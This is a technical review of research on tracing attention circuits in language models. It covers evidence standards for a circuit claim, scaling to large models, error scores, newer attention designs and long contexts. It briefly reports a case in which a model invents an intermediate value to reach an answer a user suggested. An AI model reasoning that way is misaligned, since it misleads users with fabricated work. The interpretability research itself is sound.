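A claim that a model uses a particular attention circuit should come with at least the following:

1. A description of the behaviour, the kind of text and the measure of success, written before the final test. It should also specify which parts of the model the intervention holds fixed.
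2. An intervention on the original model that targets the claimed step. For a claim about why a head attends somewhere, this means changing the feature inside the QK circuit and checking both the attention pattern and the output.
3. A control that does similar damage elsewhere. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name-movers in depth and in their effect on the output. Removing these sets didn't reveal the known backups, so general damage can't explain the result.
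4. For any claim that a head is or isn't necessary, results with later components both free and frozen, along with a search for backups.
5. At least one intervention for which the most plausible rival explanation predicts a different result.
6. A repeat on prompts that played no part in finding the circuit, including some on which it should not be active.

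## How far attention circuits have been mapped in large models

Gathering this much evidence for a circuit is slow, and researchers have mostly done it for narrow behaviours in small models. A claim to have traced circuits in a large model can therefore mean that the method runs on a model of that size, that it explains a large share of prompts, or that it captures most of the computation on a single prompt. A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on the others.

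### Size, prompts and computation

Researchers have made the most progress in scaling to larger models. Hanna and colleagues raised the model-size limit for open circuit-tracing tools from 2 billion parameters to 14 billion. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* includes a graph built from the neurons of Gemma 3 27B, and transcoders for Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters on each token. But these tools explain MLP layers. For attention layers, He and colleagues have trained Lorsa units on Llama-3.1-8B.

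In the best-known estimate, from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the share is hard to quantify, and it reflects their own judgement of prompts they chose. The graphs also held attention patterns fixed, so they could not show why heads attended where they did. Kamath and colleagues have since used QK attributions to explain some prompts on which such graphs failed, including "Aunt Sally", but they presented case studies and did not report a new success rate.

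Even on the successful prompts, Lindsey and colleagues say they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When Haiku wrote rhyming poems, they found features for a planned rhyme word in about half the poems. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or it may have planned in a way their 30 million features didn't capture.

Two scores measure how much of the computation a graph captures on one prompt. The replacement score counts only influence that never passes through an error node. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from something other than error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes. Suppose a behaviour takes five steps, and error nodes supply 10% of the input at each step. The completeness score is 0.9, but the replacement score is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. A long chain of reasoning can therefore have a low replacement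 score even when each step is mostly explained.

Better transcoders have improved these scores only slightly. *Cross-Layer TopK* compares four designs on the same 100 prompts. With 360 active features per token, the best design scored 0.04 higher on replacement and 0.008 higher on completeness than one that gives every layer the same number of active features.

The size of the error also depends on how researchers measure it. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, transcoders reconstructed MLP outputs about as accurately as replacement layers built from the model's own neurons, but they distorted the model's predictions considerably more. For attention layers, the closest figure to an error node's size is the 11.3% of variance that Lorsa left unexplained in Pythia-160M, but this doesn't show how much the missing part affects the model's predictions.

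Using neurons directly may avoid some of the error in MLP layers. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as SAE features, and they trace circuits without first training a dictionary. The equivalent for attention would be to use whole heads, which brings back the problem that some heads have several unrelated behaviours.

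A graph can also have a perfect score and still be incomplete. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model with two identical paths, either of which can produce the output alone. A search for the smallest circuit will keep one path and drop the other.

### From Chinchilla to complete replacement models

Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, is the largest model in this line of work and one of the earliest. In 2023, Tom Lieberum and others at Google DeepMind studied how it chooses the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) reports that standard techniques worked at this size, but that the researchers only partly understood what the components they found represented. The heads seemed to represent an option's place in the list, but this didn't fully explain their behaviour when the options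 had random labels. Luger and colleagues ran into a similar problem three years later with the answer selection head in Haiku.

In 2024, Curt Tigges and others tracked circuits for simple tasks during the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The same general algorithms appeared in models of different sizes, even though the heads that implemented them could change during training. Larger models tended to have larger circuits.

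Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size Anthropic hasn't published, became the main test case in 2025. Lindsey and colleagues' graphs covered far more kinds of behaviour than earlier studies, but they had gaps wherever attention mattered. In one example, a user suggests an answer to a calculation that Haiku can't do, and Haiku works backwards to invent an intermediate value that leads to that answer. The graph shows the backward reasoning but not why Haiku attends to the user's hint.

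The graphs did show one general pattern in attention. After pruning, they often contain nodes from every layer at the final token, but only nodes from early layers at the preceding tokens. This suggests that attention often moves the relevant information to the final token in early layers, and that the remaining computation happens there. Because pruning removes weak contributions, the graphs could easily omit late-layer attention that has a small effect on many prompts.

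OpenMOSS's complete replacement models, which combine Lorsa with transcoders, partly closed the attention gap. They date from February 2026, according to the release notes for the team's software package, *Llamascopium*. Two months later, Lin and colleagues announced the public graphs of Qwen3-1.7B, including one for the prompt about Dallas and Austin.

Replacement score alone is not enough to compare these graphs with older ones. Frozen heads contribute no error nodes, but whatever Lorsa fails to reconstruct becomes an error node. A graph from a complete replacement model could therefore score lower than a transcoder graph of the same prompt while explaining more of the computation.

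Another approach is to train the model further so that it has fewer attention connections to map. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) did this with models of up to 7 billion parameters in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*. The extra training left about 0.4% of the original attention connections while keeping the loss at its original level, and circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer edges. This is good evidence that a capable model can work with far fewer attention connections than models normally use, although the original model may still use the connections that the training removed.

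### Displaying heads and explaining them

Neuronpedia's HeadVis release is the largest public collection by number of heads, with a page for each of more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. Lin and Chanin, for example, sorted the 192 heads in Qwen 3.5 0.8B by induction score and found one that follows repeated mentions of a beetle species, *Glenea anticepunctata*. Data for much larger models, such as Gemma 3 27B, are available for download. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* lists further HeadVis updates in July 2026.

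These pages show that a head attends from one token to another, but the reader has to work out which features matched, where those features came from and whether the model uses the result. At one hour per head, 36,000 heads would take one person about 18 years of full-time work, and an hour may not be enough. Luger and colleagues studied four heads in detail and still lack a full explanation of at least two of them.

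A display also provides only some of the tools needed to explain a head. To study the head that compares countries with cities, Luger and colleagues relied on typing in new sentences and ranking all the model's heads by their attention between two chosen tokens. The open-source release of HeadVis supports neither function. QK attributions also require features trained on the model being studied, and training them takes much more computing power than recording attention patterns.

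The collection is still valuable because it makes selective reporting harder. If someone claims that a head performs induction, anyone can check that head's page for passages that don't fit the claim. Researchers can also sample heads at random instead of choosing the ones with the clearest patterns.

### Is size the obstacle?

Venkatesh argues that how hard a circuit is to analyse depends more on the design of the attention layer than on the model's size. Many researchers expect circuits to be harder to analyse in larger models because these can spread a computation over more components.

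In standard multi-head attention, each head has its own query, key and value matrices. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix, which reduces the memory needed to run the model. For query head i in group g,

   W_QK^i = (W_Q^i)ᵀ W_K^g,  W_OV^i = W_O^i W_V^g

Heads in the same group can still attend to different positions, but they all read content through the same value matrix.

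Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The tasks were indirect object identification, induction on random tokens, and recalling facts with one-token answers. For each task, Venkatesh ablated heads one after another and counted how many it took to cause 80% damage. The recall figures below cover only facts that all three models in a family could recall.

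| Model | Indirect object | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | More than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Within the Pythia family, the head counts don't rise steadily with model size. When Venkatesh tested each Pythia model on all the facts it knew, the count fell from 135, close to the smallest model's total of 144 heads, to 36 and then 4 as the models grew. This supports the claim that size alone is a poor guide to how many heads a task needs.

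The comparison between the families is much weaker, because one ablation in Qwen2.5 can remove more query heads than one ablation in Pythia. Each key-value head in Qwen2.5-7B serves seven query heads. If each ablation disables a whole key-value head, as the paper's description suggests, six ablations disable up to 42 of the model's 784 query heads, or 5.4%. The 28 ablations in Pythia-6.9B remove 2.7% of its 1,024 heads. Counted this way, induction is less concentrated in the Qwen model. The gap in factual recall remains large, with seven query heads in Qwen compared with 93 in Pythia.

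However, the recall result may not reflect a recall circuit. In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for both indirect objects and factual recall is in layer 0, the first layer. Ablation there lowered recall accuracy by 97.2% in the 1.5B model and 92.8% in the 7B model. Every later layer depends on the first layer's output, so removing a large part of it could damage almost any task. Such general damage would also explain why Venkatesh found the same heads for easy and hard facts, which Venkatesh presents as evidence of a stable circuit.

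As a control, Venkatesh ablated a random head in a middle layer, which did no harm. A better control would be to ablate a different key-value head in layer 0 and measure how well the model still predicts unrelated text. If its predictions also collapsed on unrelated text, the ablation would have revealed a part that the whole model needs rather than a circuit for recalling facts.

Venkatesh also reports that the number of ablations needed to break the factual recall circuit drops suddenly from eight in the 0.5B Qwen model to one in the 1.5B model. But the paper's table gives one for both models. Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in their training data, tokenizers and training recipes. To isolate the effect of grouping, researchers could train two models that are identical except for their attention design and ablate one query head at a time, by setting its output to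 zero just before W_O.

Other evidence suggests that a single behaviour may need few heads even in larger models. Xu found circuits of three to 11 heads for simple capabilities in models with 51 million to 7 billion parameters. But larger models have more behaviours, so a full map could grow quickly even if each circuit stayed small.

A map of one model may also be of limited use for the next. All six versions of the 51-million-parameter model that Xu trained learned to retrieve the code word, but each used different heads. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, then tested four more complex tasks on three models with about a billion parameters each. The search procedure worked on all three but identified different circuits.

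### What newer attention designs change

Some models use sliding-window attention, in which a head can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. With a window of 1,000 tokens, information from 3,500 tokens back must pass through at least four heads in successive layers. A circuit for a long-distance lookup could therefore contain a chain of heads, none of which attends to the original source from the final position. Models often mix these layers with full-attention layers, so the same information may also arrive in one step. In a long text, the window also excludes the first token, so a head can't output nothing by attending to that token and needs another way to do it.

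In latent attention, a layer compresses the residual stream at each position into a shorter vector, c_k = W_D x_k, and every head computes its keys and values from that vector. Leaving aside a small separate part that handles position, the QK circuit of head h becomes

   W_QK^h = (W_Q^h)ᵀ W_UK^h W_D

where W_UK^h expands the shorter vector into the head's keys. This could help researchers, because everything the layer's heads read from earlier positions has to pass through c_k, and a single sparse autoencoder could describe it. But changing c_k affects both where the heads attend and what they copy. To test the QK circuit alone, researchers would have to intervene on the keys after the layer has computed them.

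Linear attention removes softmax. If a_q is the query vector at position q, b_k and v_k are the key and value vectors at position k, and φ is a fixed function, a basic version computes

   output(q) = Σ_k (φ(a_q) · φ(b_k)) v_k = S_q φ(a_q), with S_q = Σ_k v_k φ(b_k)ᵀ

The matrix S_q is a running memory to which each new token adds. In this version, attention weights don't have to sum to a fixed total, so adding a strong match doesn't reduce the weight on other positions. This would remove much of the difficulty that softmax causes for attribution. However, S_q has a fixed size, so stored items interfere with each other more as the text gets longer. Many newer versions also let old content fade or overwrite it, so an explanation has to account for everything between the source and the query.

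There is some evidence that findings about ordinary attention carry over to designs with a running memory. OpenMOSS reported in 2024 that transformers and Mamba models have similar features and circuits. *All Routes Lead to Collapse* (2026) compares attention, state-space models, recurrent mixing and routing along the residual stream, and finds that information flow becomes concentrated in all four. This concentration comes partly from a system's fixed structure and partly from what it learns. But this shared tendency doesn't show how any particular lookup works, so researchers would still have to trace circuits in each design.

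### Long contexts

Most circuits described so far come from prompts of a sentence or two, partly because attribution graphs grow quickly with prompt length. Hanna and colleagues note that the number of active features rises in proportion to the number of tokens. The table of influences has an entry for every pair of features, so its size grows with the square of the prompt length.

At 360 active features per token, a prompt of 100 tokens has 36,000 features and a table of about 1.3 billion entries, or about 5 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. A prompt of 10,000 tokens has 3.6 million features, and its table would need about 52 terabytes. Calculating what influenced each feature also requires a separate backward pass through the model. The circuit-tracer library can limit the number of features it traces, but it may then leave out many weak influences that are important together.

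Attention adds to the computation needed for mapping, because a single head has about 50 million pairs of positions in a text of 10,000 tokens, and each pair has its own table of feature interactions. Researchers can study only the pairs with large attention weights, but this misses inhibition, where features reduce a head's attention to a token. It might also miss heads that spread their attention thinly over thousands of tokens.

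Short prompts may also mislead researchers about how a head behaves in long ones, because its attention depends on how many positions compete for it and how far away they are. Researchers could check this by taking a circuit they have already explained, such as the one for "Aunt Sally", and inserting more and more unrelated text between the two mentions of "Aunt" in the prompt. If the model still predicted "Sally" but different heads carried the information, the short-prompt circuit would be only part of the explanation.

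### Could researchers map a whole model?

Lindsey and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on what such methods can achieve, and think that work on the known limitations can close the gap. A trained reader can often spot the key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in an hour or two. But Lindsey and colleagues describe the model's mechanisms as so complex that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could represent them faithfully, and they don't expect cross-layer transcoders to be the best long-term way of describing models. They also warn that finding no sign of danger in a model with their present methods would be only modest evidence that the model was safe.

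Mapping looks more promising in models trained to be interpretable. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models whose weights are mostly zero. In a circuit for closing quotation marks in Python code, the first MLP layer detects the opening quotation mark and whether it is single or double. An attention channel in layer 10 uses the detection as a key and the type as a value, so later tokens attend to the opening mark and copy its type. In a post announcing the work, leogao (2025) says that the circuits are global, so they don't have to be retraced for each prompt. That would remove one of the main limitations of attribution graphs. But these models are trained from scratch to have sparse weights, and the result doesn't show that ordinary models contain equally simple circuits.

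A full map of an ordinary model would require automated labelling, because the model has too many parts for people to label by hand. At ten seconds each, a person would need more than 80,000 hours to label the 30 million features used for Haiku. A language model can write labels much faster, but someone still has to check whether they are right, and Hanna and colleagues call the best way to do this an open question. For example, Neuronpedia labels one Lorsa unit in the last layer of Qwen3-1.7B as "say 'lp'", but gives no score for how well the label predicts the unit's activity.

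Labels can also be correct but too vague to be useful. When Lin and colleagues prepared pages for one of the weight-sparse models, trained only on Python code, the usual labelling method produced descriptions such as "snippets of code". A method written for Python produced more specific ones, such as "for loop and its iterable". A large model handles many subjects, so it could need many specialised methods like this.

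Small error rates also add up across a circuit. If each label has a 90% chance of being right and the errors are independent, all the labels in a 20-node circuit will be right only about 12% of the time. Even a full set of correct labels wouldn't describe how the parts interact. The test with the two "green" features showed that a description of what activates a feature may not reveal whether the model uses it for a particular answer.

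Automated checking, which Luger and colleagues propose for descriptions of heads, may therefore help more than automated labelling. Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim have set a strict test in a project that Lin and colleagues describe. They pick weights at random from a weight-sparse model, set each one to zero, and look at the texts where this changes the model's predictions. They count a weight as understood only if they can write a short program that correctly predicts when it matters. Because they choose the weights at random, their success rate would be a direct estimate of how much of the model people understand.
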